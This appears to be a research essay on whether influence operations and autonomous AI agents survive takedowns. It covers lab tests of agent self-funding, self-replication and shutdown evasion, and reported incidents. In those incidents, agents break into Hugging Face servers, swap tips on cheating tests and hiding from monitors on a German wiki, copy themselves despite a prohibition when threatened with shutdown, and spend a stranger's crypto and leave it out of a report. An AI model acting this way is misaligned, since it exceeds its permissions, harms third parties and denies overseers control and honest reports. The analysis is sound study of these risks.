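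News Front, a pro-Russian outlet based in Crimea, put more work into disguise. In May 2020 Facebook removed 140 accounts, pages and groups linked to it and a related site, and several platforms probably blocked links to its domains. News Front then set up mirror sites, which carried its articles at addresses with no visible connection to it. One group of researchers found eight, and Riddell and colleagues later found nine more, one for each language edition. Their plain black-and-white home pages did not mention News Front, but clicking on an article led to a page with its logo. People who appeared to be real employees helped spread the links, which suggests that the outlet wasn't very worried about being identified.

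The third case, a supposed right-wing news site called the Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens, hardly reacted. The FBI linked it to people from the Internet Research Agency, and Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn removed its accounts. Riddell and colleagues saw no attempt to return to those platforms. The site stayed on Gab and Parler, two smaller networks that had not acted against it, and published over 30 articles in the two weeks after its exposure. One contributor, who had been paid $75, wrote that he didn't mind if the money came from Saint Petersburg.

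### The Internet Research Agency and Spamouflage

In February 2018 American prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, its financier Yevgeny Prigozhin and 12 other Russians over interference in the 2016 election. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, and the charges made the agency famous without removing its staff or money. By 2020 people connected with the agency were working through the front organisation in Ghana, the right-wing newsroom and its left-wing counterpart, Peace Data. The charges may have encouraged the use of fronts and unwitting freelancers, though the operators already had enough reason to use them.

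Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, two months after leading a mutiny against Russia's military leadership. The agency had depended on his money, so his death tested whether it could survive in a way no American court could. Much less is known about what happened to it afterwards. According to sergeicristo336888 in *A Week in Operations*, a newsletter from November 2026, French investigators found two of his former associates paying media outlets and organising political events in Central Africa through a network called GlobUshad. Some of his people evidently continued influence work, but that doesn't establish that the agency survived, since Prigozhin had many businesses and the two men may never have worked there.

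The Chinese network Spamouflage has a longer record of removals than either. In August 2023 Meta said it had found thousands of accounts and called the network "the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation in the world", according to Nextgov's *Meta report spotlights ‘largest known’ foreign influence effort across social media platforms* (2023). In April 2026 DFRLab described a Spamouflage network that targeted elections to the Tibetan parliament-in-exile with growing sophistication. On 30 October 2026 Graphika's *The #Americans* reported three sets of accounts linked to Spamouflage that posed as American voters.

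"Linked to" leaves open whether one organisation runs all of this. Spamouflage is the researchers' name for accounts that behave alike, and several Chinese contractors using similar methods might look like one very durable network. Platforms' totals have a similar problem. Meta disrupted 39 influence networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China between 2017 and 2024, according to Social Media Today, but calculating a survival rate from those figures would require a rule for when a returning network counts as new. Together with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the figures do show that the same three countries are still the leading sources of foreign operations, so the sponsors have persisted whether or not individual networks have.

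### What a state sponsor changes

The Social Design Agency doesn't depend on paying customers as a booter does. The Insider reports that the EU's decision of November 2026 describes the agency's campaigns as financed and controlled by the Presidential Administration, with Kiriyenko approving the major ones. The people sanctioned included writers, cartoonists, a systems administrator and an "anti-monitoring operator", who countered efforts to detect the agency's work. A small criminal group could hardly afford a full-time employee for that. Lyndell puts the whole team at several hundred people.

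These people are also out of reach. The sanctions freeze their assets in the EU and bar them from entering it, which may mean little to a cartoonist in Moscow who is paid in roubles. Just Security expects indictments to achieve little while the accused stay in countries that won't extradite them, and considers sanctions more effective because they restrict money. Doppelganger gives that view limited support, since the agency was still running campaigns in late 2026 after the EU sanctioned it in July 2023 and the United States in March 2024. Sanctions did help indirectly, by making the purchase of an American domain a crime, which gave prosecutors one of their grounds for seizure.

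A contractor with a state client has to please that client. In 2021, Riddell and colleagues asked whether orders from above and quotas determine how operators respond to exposure. They had no answer, but later evidence suggests that quotas matter. According to Adevărul, Prigozhin's trolls had posting quotas. Doppelganger's accounts spent months posting links that didn't work, which would make sense if their operators' employer counted posts rather than readers. Nazari's report discusses this under the heading "Lazy Contractors?" The folder prepared for the Presidential Administration included articles debunking the yacht story alongside politicians' posts repeating it, so exposure can help a contractor justify its budget.

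State sponsorship probably explains much of this persistence, but this is unproven. Nobody has compared state-backed operations with similar private ones after the same kind of takedown, and published cases over-represent operations that survived, as they do for scam networks. Riddell and colleagues note that some operators close down as soon as they are exposed. Sponsorship also brings its own weakness, because the sponsor can end the operation at any time.

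A self-funding agent operation would be more like the booter than Doppelganger. Without a sponsor, it couldn't afford to spend months posting broken links, and each takedown that drove away customers would also reduce the money available for rebuilding. If a state paid for its servers, it could survive without customers, but it would then survive because of the sponsor, not because it was an agent.

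### Survival without an audience

The surviving operations look much weaker when judged by their reach. DFRLab found no evidence that the 12 replacement sites spread widely on social media, partly because X had suspended many of the accounts that promoted them. Alethea found little authentic engagement with any single post in the October 2026 campaign. Spamouflage also had almost no real audience, and real people who came across its posts often replied that the account was fake, according to WQCS (2023).

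One can argue from this that an operation that returns without an audience has been contained, like a booter that reopens but gets few visitors. The sponsor keeps paying and the staff keep posting, but few people read the posts. Enforcement has kept the operation away from the people it wanted to reach, so its return would not count as a failure of enforcement. On this view, the right-wing newsroom's retreat to Gab and Parler was a success for the larger platforms.

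View counts that seem to contradict this may be inflated. Nazari's 959 posts had over 4.1 million views by X's own figures, or about 4,300 each, but Nazari considers the number unreliable because the agency may have used bots to inflate it. Before the 2026 midterms, a fake video from Matryoshka, another Russian operation, had 155,300 views but two likes and no reposts, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*. Views of such posts could climb to 200,000 within an hour and then stop abruptly, which is not how real audiences behave.

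Low average engagement can still hide an occasional success. Lyndell concludes that the Doppelganger team has had more failures than successes, but traces the yacht story from a Russian newspaper to DC Weekly and on to members of the US Congress. In December 2023 JD Vance, then a senator, spoke on a podcast about Americans losing benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. An account with no followers can matter if its story reaches someone with millions of them. The agency needs this to happen only occasionally, and researchers who measure engagement with ordinary posts will miss it.

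Influence operations that lack an audience may also reach readers through chatbots and search engines. Google has already indexed the fabricated articles from the October 2026 campaign, and Alethea warns that chatbots could cite them. Articles found this way don't need followers, so suspending the accounts that promote them would help less. So far this is a risk, with no measured effect. At least three of the imitation encyclopedias aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election have since been blocked, and the prime minister whom the campaign attacked won easily, though his victory doesn't prove that the sites persuaded nobody.

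Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, argues that posts with little engagement can still serve the operators if they help to undermine trust, LB.ua reports. She may be right, but the claim is very hard to test. If an operation can succeed with either a large or a small audience, measuring its reach can't show whether it succeeded.

### The cost of keeping it contained

Containment also has to be repeated. Miguel and colleagues point out that every exposure of Doppelganger takes staff time and legal fees from small budgets and can put researchers' safety at risk, while the operators seem well funded. Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, says in GlobeNewswire's *The consequences are extremely serious* (2026) that banned material can be repackaged "at basically no cost". Three years after the EU banned Russian media outlets, her organisation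 tested access to them through the largest internet providers in six EU countries and found that the providers effectively blocked fewer than a quarter of the attempts. These figures suggest that a state paying a few hundred staff can keep many more people busy abroad.

But tracking takes much less effort for a platform, which can see a network directly, than for outsiders, who have to reconstruct it from public posts. Nazari found that on any given day Doppelganger's many throwaway links led back to the same few internet addresses, so X could have caught them by looking for bursts of different links that shared an address. The researchers published their tracking method in September 2024 and by December saw no sign that X had acted on it. X did act in October 2026, and Alethea estimates that suspensions had removed about three-quarters of the campaign's 150,000 replies by the day after its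 third wave.

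## Laboratory tests of agents earning money and copying themselves

An agent operation without a sponsor would have to do much of what the Russian state and its contractor's staff do for Doppelganger. It would need to earn money, pay its bills, open accounts, obtain computing power, set up working copies and carry on after an interruption. Researchers have tested most of these abilities separately, in simplified settings. Agents became far better at paid work during 2026, but the main tests of copying used models from 2025 or earlier.

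### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how much real freelance work an AI agent can do to a professional standard. Scale AI, an American data company, built it with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index's 240 jobs come from 358 freelancers on the hiring website Upwork and include audio editing, 3D modelling, architecture and data analysis. The median job paid $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

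When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the jobs. Qu and colleagues still quoted that figure in April 2026, but it is now out of date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 had 41.3% on the leaderboard of 10 November, according to a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next two models had only about 21% each. With 240 jobs, chance alone could move Claude Fable 5.2's score by about six percentage points either way.

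Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a job. By July the testers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the money ran out. A real operation could use the same methods, but it would have to pay for them.

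The index also gives the agent its jobs, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, agree on a price, answer questions and get paid. It excludes work that requires direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the index's tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole professions. Newer tests on less clearly defined work support their argument. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

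A fraudulent operation would need different skills, because it has to win a victim's trust and nobody compares its work with a professional's. The index is therefore a better guide to whether an agent could support itself honestly than to whether it could run an investment fraud.

### Income after compute costs

An agent makes a profit only if its income from successful jobs also covers the cost of failed ones. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and operating costs together. The Remote Labor Index measures "cost savings", but it counts a failed job as a saving of zero, however much the agent spent on it.

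The table gives rough estimates from the published figures by multiplying each model's success rate by the median price of a job, $200, and by the mean, about $633.

| Model | Success rate | Expected income per $200 job | Expected income at the mean price | Spending cap per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | $5 | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $13 | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $17 | $53 | $50 |
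| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $100 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $83 | $261 | Not reported |

If the agents had spent up to their caps, the first four would all have lost money on a typical $200 job. At the mean price, Opus 4.8 would have made about $3 a job and the other three would still have lost money. Their real costs were lower, because the testers set the caps high enough for most jobs to finish without reaching them. If Fable 5.2 cost the full $150 a job, it would lose about $67 on each $200 job but make about $111 at the mean price.

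The mean price is the right one to use for an agent that takes every job, provided it succeeds as often on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. This may be roughly true, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on jobs that had taken people longer, and longer jobs presumably tend to pay more. On these figures, an agent that funded itself through freelance work would have fallen far short of covering its costs in 2025 but could plausibly make a profit by late 2026.

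But the estimate leaves out the effect of disappointed clients. Even Fable 5.2 produced unacceptable work on 59% of the jobs. A freelancer with that record would soon have bad reviews, and the website might close the account.

An agent could avoid this by taking only jobs it is good at and delivering only good work, but it would have to be able to judge both. The testers found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. They also built an automated judge to replace their human evaluators, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. An agent that relied on such a judge would deliver nearly three jobs for every one that a client would accept. In one architecture job, GPT-5.5 passed off a picture from an image generator as a view of its 3D model, and a judge would have had to open the model to see that it was malformed.

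The index may also overstate income, because it assumes that clients would keep paying what they paid people. A client who can get the same result from the same commercial model for $50 or $150 has little reason to pay an unknown agent $600. Competition would push prices down towards the cost of computing, leaving little surplus to pay for new copies.

There is little field evidence on earnings. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and brought in about $200 in a week, or $29 a day in revenue, but they don't give its costs. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in certain configurations, or $24 a day. An agent with that income and that cost would have about $5 a day left. But the two figures come from different systems, and one week is too short to show that the income would last.

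Another way to study profit is to give the agent some starting money and have it run a simulated small firm, such as a vending machine business, with simulated customers and suppliers. The agent has to order stock, set prices and pay regular costs over a long period, so the test can reveal mistakes that build up over weeks and wouldn't show up in a single freelance job. The final balance doesn't show whether the agent can support itself unless the test also charges it for its computing. Simulated customers may also be easier to satisfy than real ones, who can complain, demand refunds or try to cheat the agent.

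### Payments, accounts and computing power

Once an agent has money, paying a bill is probably one of the easier steps. Qu and colleagues explain that whoever has the cryptographic key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, so the agent doesn't need a bank account in a person's name. Tools for moving money are also becoming more common. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined more than 1,000 public connectors that let AI systems use financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents make transactions rather than only read data. The institute relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the connectors worked.

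Accounts are harder to get, because many suppliers require an identity check. The institute's RepliBench has 20 tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing the checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In its results from the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages of copying. But the tests are simplified versions of the real actions, and the institute warns that passing them does not guarantee success in a real setting. A real provider can also ask for more documents.

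The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, judged in February 2026 that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible and that identity checks remained an obstacle. Results from the Remote Labor Index have since made part of the first judgement out of date. The jobs in the index took people 29 hours on average, and an agent can now do two-fifths of them acceptably without help. However, AI models finish some of that work in minutes, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can stay in business for weeks. Qu and colleagues think that small early errors are the main difficulty over long periods, because an agent keeps building on its own earlier output. The index doesn't include identity checks, so its results don't affect the second judgement.

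### Setting up a working copy

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides copying into stages. The agent has to get a model's weights, obtain computing power, install itself there and keep its access. The institute later reported success rates over time for 11 of the 20 tests. On those, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

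This is a large improvement in about two years, but 60% is an average over separate tests, not the probability that a model could copy itself. A model that is good at the early stages can have a high average while rarely finishing the last one. For example, a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of two stages and 30% of the time at each of two others averages 60%, but if the stages are independent, it completes all four only 7% of the time. The actual results were similarly uneven, and the models were weakest at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. The institute concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

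That conclusion applies to models released by October 2025. The best agent at that time could do 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index jobs, so models have clearly become more capable since. Their ability to copy themselves has probably improved too, but the gain in freelance work doesn't show by how much, because skills such as audio editing have little to do with keeping access to a server whose owner wants to remove the agent.

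An agent built on an openly published model could skip the stage of obtaining weights, since anyone can download them. The institute's report cites external estimates that such models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Someone launching such an agent would therefore give up some of its ability to earn money but would not depend on a model provider.

### Escaping a shutdown

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (latest version February 2026) includes a test of whether an agent can keep going while something repeatedly shuts it down. The researchers put each agent in charge of keeping a service available on a cluster, which is a set of computers that software manages together. An automated process then kept reducing the number of running copies. The agent could add copies to the original group, where the process would keep removing them, or set up a separate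 group that the process did not touch. Only setting up the separate group counted as completing the task.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports results for 21 model variants from 2024 to mid-2025. On average across these variants, agents started at least one new copy in 62% of runs but set up a separate group in only 12%.

| Model | Started at least one new copy | Set up a separate group |
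|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 90% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 10% |
| The other 14 variants | 0–100% | 0% |

Many agents failed because they did not change their approach. One repeatedly restored its original group to nine copies after the number fell. This resembles a booter reopening on the same kind of domain that police have just seized, except that the booter's owner can learn from the experience. Other agents succeeded without noticing. One set up a stable new group, but created another when it saw that the old one was still shrinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in 80% of its runs.

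Copies cost nothing in this test, so an agent lost no money by starting unnecessary ones. A self-funding agent that kept making this mistake would spend its reserves on the copies and might become easier to notice.

The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten runs per model. If so, they are imprecise. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would still score zero about one time in nine, so some of the 14 variants that scored zero may have had some ability. The test also left out newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the same report examined for other risks.

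The larger limitation is that every agent began with permission to use the cluster. None had to earn money, open an account or pass an identity check, and whoever ran the cluster could have deleted the new group as easily as the old one. The proprietary models can't have copied their own weights, so an agent running on one could pass this test and still depend on one host and one model provider.

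The agents in this test had orders to keep a service running, and copying themselves was a way to obey. Whether an agent would copy itself without being asked is a separate question. In an earlier experiment, the same project asked agents to keep a service from becoming overloaded and did not mention copying. Larger models within a family tended to copy themselves more, and models with explicit reasoning were generally more restrained. Some agents copied themselves when threatened with shutdown, even though the researchers had prohibited it. The UK institute, by contrast, had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This disagreement matters less when the person launching an operation is determined, because that person can tell the agent to make copies.

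### From single tests to the whole chain

An operation needs all of these abilities together. Suppose that an agent has an 80% chance of success at each of six steps: earning, paying, opening an account, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and recovering from an interruption. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all six is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

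Signal65, a commercial testing company, reported the same effect in office work. A model that completed 98.6% of single jobs finished only about 90% of five-step workflows for IT professionals. A 98.6% success rate at each of five steps would give 93% overall, and the rest of the loss came from the extra steps in which the model had to look up information.

The steps may not be independent, though. If the same 20% of agents failed at everything and the rest never failed, the chance of completing the chain would be 80%. If different agents failed at different steps, the chance could be close to zero. The separate test scores are compatible with both cases, so only a test of the whole chain could show how often agents complete it.

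Retries can greatly raise this figure. If an agent can try each step twice and the attempts are independent, both attempts fail 4% of the time, so its chance of completing all six steps is 0.96⁶, or about 78%. With three attempts at each step, the chance is about 95%. A launcher can also start several agents and needs only one to succeed. Ten independent agents, each with a 26% chance and no retries, have a 95% chance of at least one success.

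An agent gets these gains only if it notices that it has failed, can try again, and has a real chance of succeeding the second time. The agents that kept making new groups after succeeding couldn't tell success from failure. A provider that refuses one application may refuse the next for the same reason, and a second attempt can draw attention to the first. If five of the six steps allow a retry but the identity check does not, the chance of completing the chain falls from 78% to 65%. If every retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt, the chance stays at 26%.

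An agent that can copy itself most of the time may still be too unreliable to replace its losses, because failed attempts and retries cost money. In the worked example of population growth, each copy had a surplus of $6 a day, a new copy cost $20 and takedowns removed 20% of the copies each day. Suppose the $20 is spread evenly over the six steps and an attempt ends at the first failure. Without retries, the agent spends an average of $47 for each working copy, so each copy can fund only 0.13 new copies a day and the operation dies out. With one retry per step, a working copy costs about $28 and the rate rises to 0.22 a day, just above the takedown rate.

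Some steps also have to succeed repeatedly. An agent that has to pay its server bill every week, and succeeds 99% of the time, has a 59% chance of making every payment for a year. If the host sends reminders before closing the account, the agent gets another chance to pay, unless the host has already decided to remove the agent.

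## Agents observed on the open internet

In laboratory tests, researchers supply the computers and decide when each run ends. Agents on the open internet use other people's servers, websites and money, and those people may try to stop them. Companies, researchers and journalists have described a handful of cases of agents operating this way in some detail.

| Case | Who paid | Where the model ran | Who tried to stop it |
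|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's computers | OpenAI, a week after the main attack |
| Messages on a German wiki, May–June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's computers | The wiki's moderators, then apparently OpenAI |
| Spending from a test wallet, June 2026 | OpenAI, plus fees from a stranger's wallet | OpenAI's computers | Nobody, because nobody noticed |
| Spore.fun, from December 2024 | Buyers of the agents' tokens | Servers in the Phala network | Nobody, as far as is known |
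| The "owner died" experiment, November 2026 | The experimenter | Google's computers | The experimenter, with a disputed result |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking an OpenAI test of how well two of the company's models, one of them an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

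The agents communicated by turning a shared system for installing software into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of single runs. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

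Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day, nine days after its agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed earlier chances. One internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

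OpenAI had already wiped the message board once by accident. Heavy use by the agents crashed the shared system on 4 July. The next day, staff took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which erased the notes. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had built a new board by a different method. The agents therefore had a board again three days after the shutdown, and about one day after the tests resumed.

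This wasn't survival of a takedown, though, because the people in charge of the repair didn't know the board mattered and weren't trying to close it. The new agents existed only because OpenAI had launched them. But they may have kept a habit from the old board, because the research model had done part of its training while that board was in use. If it learned there to look for other agents, cleaning the servers wouldn't have removed the habit. On 19 July, agents running on a different model also found key material that earlier agents had left on the servers and used it to regain administrator access.

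When OpenAI set out to stop the agents, it succeeded. On 20 July it disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it had reported the whole family of research models shut down and locked away their weights. On 29 July it found one more version, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI does not suggest that this version was hiding. Even so, OpenAI took nine days to find everything on its own computers, and finding copies on rented servers around the world would presumably take longer.

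The agents made no effort to be hard to remove. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls them rogue but not sovereign because they neither copied their weights nor looked for replacement computing power. They used the servers they broke into to fetch data and relay commands, while the model itself stayed at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, some agents even agreed to end their own runs early so that others could learn how the scoring worked, which agents trying to stay in operation would be unlikely to do.

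The attack was also fading before anyone at OpenAI intervened. Many runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Their investigation covered almost nothing after 13 July, so the account of the shutdown comes only from OpenAI. The case is good evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate for days without the company that runs them noticing. It is unknown whether the agents could have survived a takedown, because they had not prepared for one and stopped when OpenAI stopped them.

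### A removal attempt on a German wiki

An earlier episode comes closer to testing what happens when agents are removed. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit, to swap tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", so the operation was not well disguised.

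In June the wiki's moderators noticed the traffic and started deleting pages. The agents put up backup pages, and one agent posted directions to a backup for the others. According to SiliconANGLE, visitors using addresses on OpenAI's own network first appeared on 21 June, browsing as people would, and the editing stopped the next day. The Nightingale researchers infer from this timing that OpenAI's staff discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of them. The editing would also have stopped if the agents' run had happened to finish that day, though that would be quite a coincidence.

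If the inference is right, the moderators could delete what the agents wrote but couldn't stop them from writing it again somewhere else, while OpenAI could end the runs, and apparently did so within about a day. The agents' backup pages couldn't prevent that. Neither could their "heartbeat" pages, which only let them work out when their sessions were about to end.

Sources disagree on how long the agents lasted on the wiki. Nolan gives roughly two months, while SiliconANGLE dates the first successful edit to 24 May, which would make it about four weeks. Either way, the agents were active for weeks on a public website under names that pointed to their owner.

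### The test wallet

Neither group of agents handled much money. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had spent somebody else's cryptocurrency. The title of Grigera Naón's (2026) report, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet*, makes the theft sound bigger than it was. The agent's job was to update a trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain where developers use tokens with almost no real-world value.

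OpenAI had not given the agent a funded wallet or permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free tokens, the agent checked 362 wallets whose passwords were publicly known and used one that held enough to pay the fees. Its reasoning, quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, includes a question about whether this was ethical, followed by the conclusion that the tokens were "effectively abandoned". The agent then finished its task and left the spending out of its final report.

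This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI found it on 25 September in an audit of old runs. The three-month delay matters more than the amount, because OpenAI had the agent's full reasoning and a log of its actions. A bank or cloud company with an agent as a customer would see much less.

The case is weak evidence about self-funding, though, because the agent earned nothing, OpenAI paid for its computing, and it stopped when its work was done. The wallet was also about the easiest possible target, since its password was publicly known and its contents were worthless. Owners of real money usually protect it better and complain when it disappears.

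### Spore.fun

Agents that fund themselves have existed since at least December 2024, when the team behind Phala Network launched an experiment called Spore.fun. Phala rents out computers whose processors isolate a program from the machine's owner. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a study of the experiment based on blockchain records, two interviews with the developers and 17,214 posts by the original agent.

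Each agent began by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends mostly on online attention. People bought the token, and the agent used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, the agent could create copies of itself with slightly altered settings. If it didn't reach that target within a set time, such as 14 days, it was programmed to destroy itself.

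The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations, with two in the first, then six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were gone. The original was still running after nearly five months, with $114,072 in its wallet. Hu and Rong don't give the descendants' lifespans, but none can have lasted five months.

That balance would keep one copy going for 13 years at $24 a day, the running cost in the earlier worked example. But the study doesn't report what the wallet held. If much of it was the agent's own token, selling it would have pushed down the price. A balance also isn't income, and speculators who buy a token because it is fashionable may not buy it again next year. One developer described the market as "so hot" when the first two offspring appeared, and the study mentions a later "meme-coin winter".

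Traders known as snipers did much of the early damage by watching the wallets that paid for new launches and buying up each new token as soon as it appeared, which left other buyers little reason to join in. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out the first generation, though the original agent survived. The developers responded by changing how agents launched tokens, and changed it again when the first fix annoyed honest buyers. The later generations might not have existed without those changes.

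The agents depended on people in other ways too:

- The developers held a kill switch that could end any agent.
- The team that built the experiment came from the network that rented the agents their computers.
- The agents found their buyers on X, which can suspend accounts and requires a verified phone number from those that use its developer tools.
- All the agents ran on the same language model.

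Published descriptions of Spore.fun often leave out the kill switch. Phala claims on its page about the project that the agents evolve "without human intervention". *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) cites Spore.fun as an example of agents running with "no human able to reach in and stop them". Botao Amber Hu is an author of both that paper and the case study that describes the kill switch. A sealed processor can keep outsiders from changing what an agent does, but Spore.fun's makers could still turn its agents off.

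Spore.fun's 13 descendant agents died because of poor market conditions and a rule that killed unprofitable agents. Nobody is known to have tried to remove any of the experiment's agents against their makers' wishes, so these deaths can't be used to estimate a takedown rate. The experiment does show that an agent could raise money, pay its own bills and make copies, provided that people maintained the system and the public kept buying tokens.

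A later experiment relied less on speculation and needed even more help. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks, gave each a fixed monthly budget, and treated any agent that used up its budget as dead. Software woke one agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep until the researchers lengthened the interval.

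The agents produced what Masumori and colleagues call "a first self-earned external income". But websites blocked several of their attempts to make money, and logins repeatedly failed. People created the agents' accounts, repaired faults and made changes that the agents requested. The researchers say much of this help was necessary because an agent can't obtain an identity on its own, the same obstacle that identity checks pose in laboratory tests.

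### The agent told that its owner had died

The most dramatic and least reliable claim comes from a software developer who calls himself Vechen. On 22 November 2026 he posted on X that he had told several AI models that their owner was dead and that they needed nobody's permission to act. The Korean news site OhmyNews relayed his account. One model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, reportedly checked the bank balance and its subscription's expiry date, then saved its keys elsewhere, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and started about 40 subordinate agents. They reportedly entered online contests for AI systems and won about $5 in 30 hours.

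OhmyNews describes no independent check of any of this, so it should count as one man's claim. The agent's search for money was also less spontaneous than the story suggests, and fairly predictable given the setup. Vechen had connected the model to software he had written, which lets an agent schedule its own work and rewrite its own code. He had told the agent that a human would soon stop funding it, or at least let it find out, and had removed the need to ask permission.

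The agent earned $5 in 30 hours, or $4 a day. That is a sixth of the daily cost of running one copy in the worked example, and this agent had about 40 helpers. OhmyNews doesn't report the agent's costs, which a prepaid subscription may have covered temporarily. Unless its computing was extraordinarily cheap, the agent would have run out of money when any such subscription ended. Contest prizes are also an unreliable source of income.

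Vechen tried to stop the agent, but whether he succeeded is disputed. He wrote that he had cut off its internet connection, its Google Cloud access and the site where it earned money, "and none of it worked". This most naturally means that the cuts failed and the agent kept running, but OhmyNews took it to mean that the agent's functions no longer worked and so it had stopped.

The technical details slightly favour OhmyNews' reading. Gemini runs on Google's computers, so an agent can't use it from a machine with no internet connection. The agent could have continued only if another copy of its program was running elsewhere with its own access to a model. OhmyNews says the agent had stored keys elsewhere but doesn't mention such a copy. Even if there was one, Google could presumably have stopped it by closing the account it used. An experimenter unplugging his own project is also a much weaker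 opponent than a police force or a platform's security team.

### Looking for a survivor

Nobody seems to have documented a self-funding agent operation that survived a determined effort to remove it. OpenAI paid for its agents, Spore.fun's agents faced no known takedown, and Vechen's agent probably earned less than it cost. Ball, writing after the Hugging Face incident, expected sovereign agents "sooner or later", but neither Ball nor Qu and colleagues gave an existing example.

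An operation that hides well would produce the same silence as one that doesn't exist, so the lack of a report can't settle the matter. How much it counts depends on how likely such an operation would be to come to light. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the silence, that at least one exists, and let *d* be the chance that it would have become public by now if it did. Then

probability that one exists, given silence = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

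Suppose *p* is 10%. If *d*, the chance that a real operation would have become public, was 20%, the lack of public cases lowers the probability only to about 8%. If *d* was 80%, the probability falls to about 2%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the strength of the argument depends mostly on *d*.

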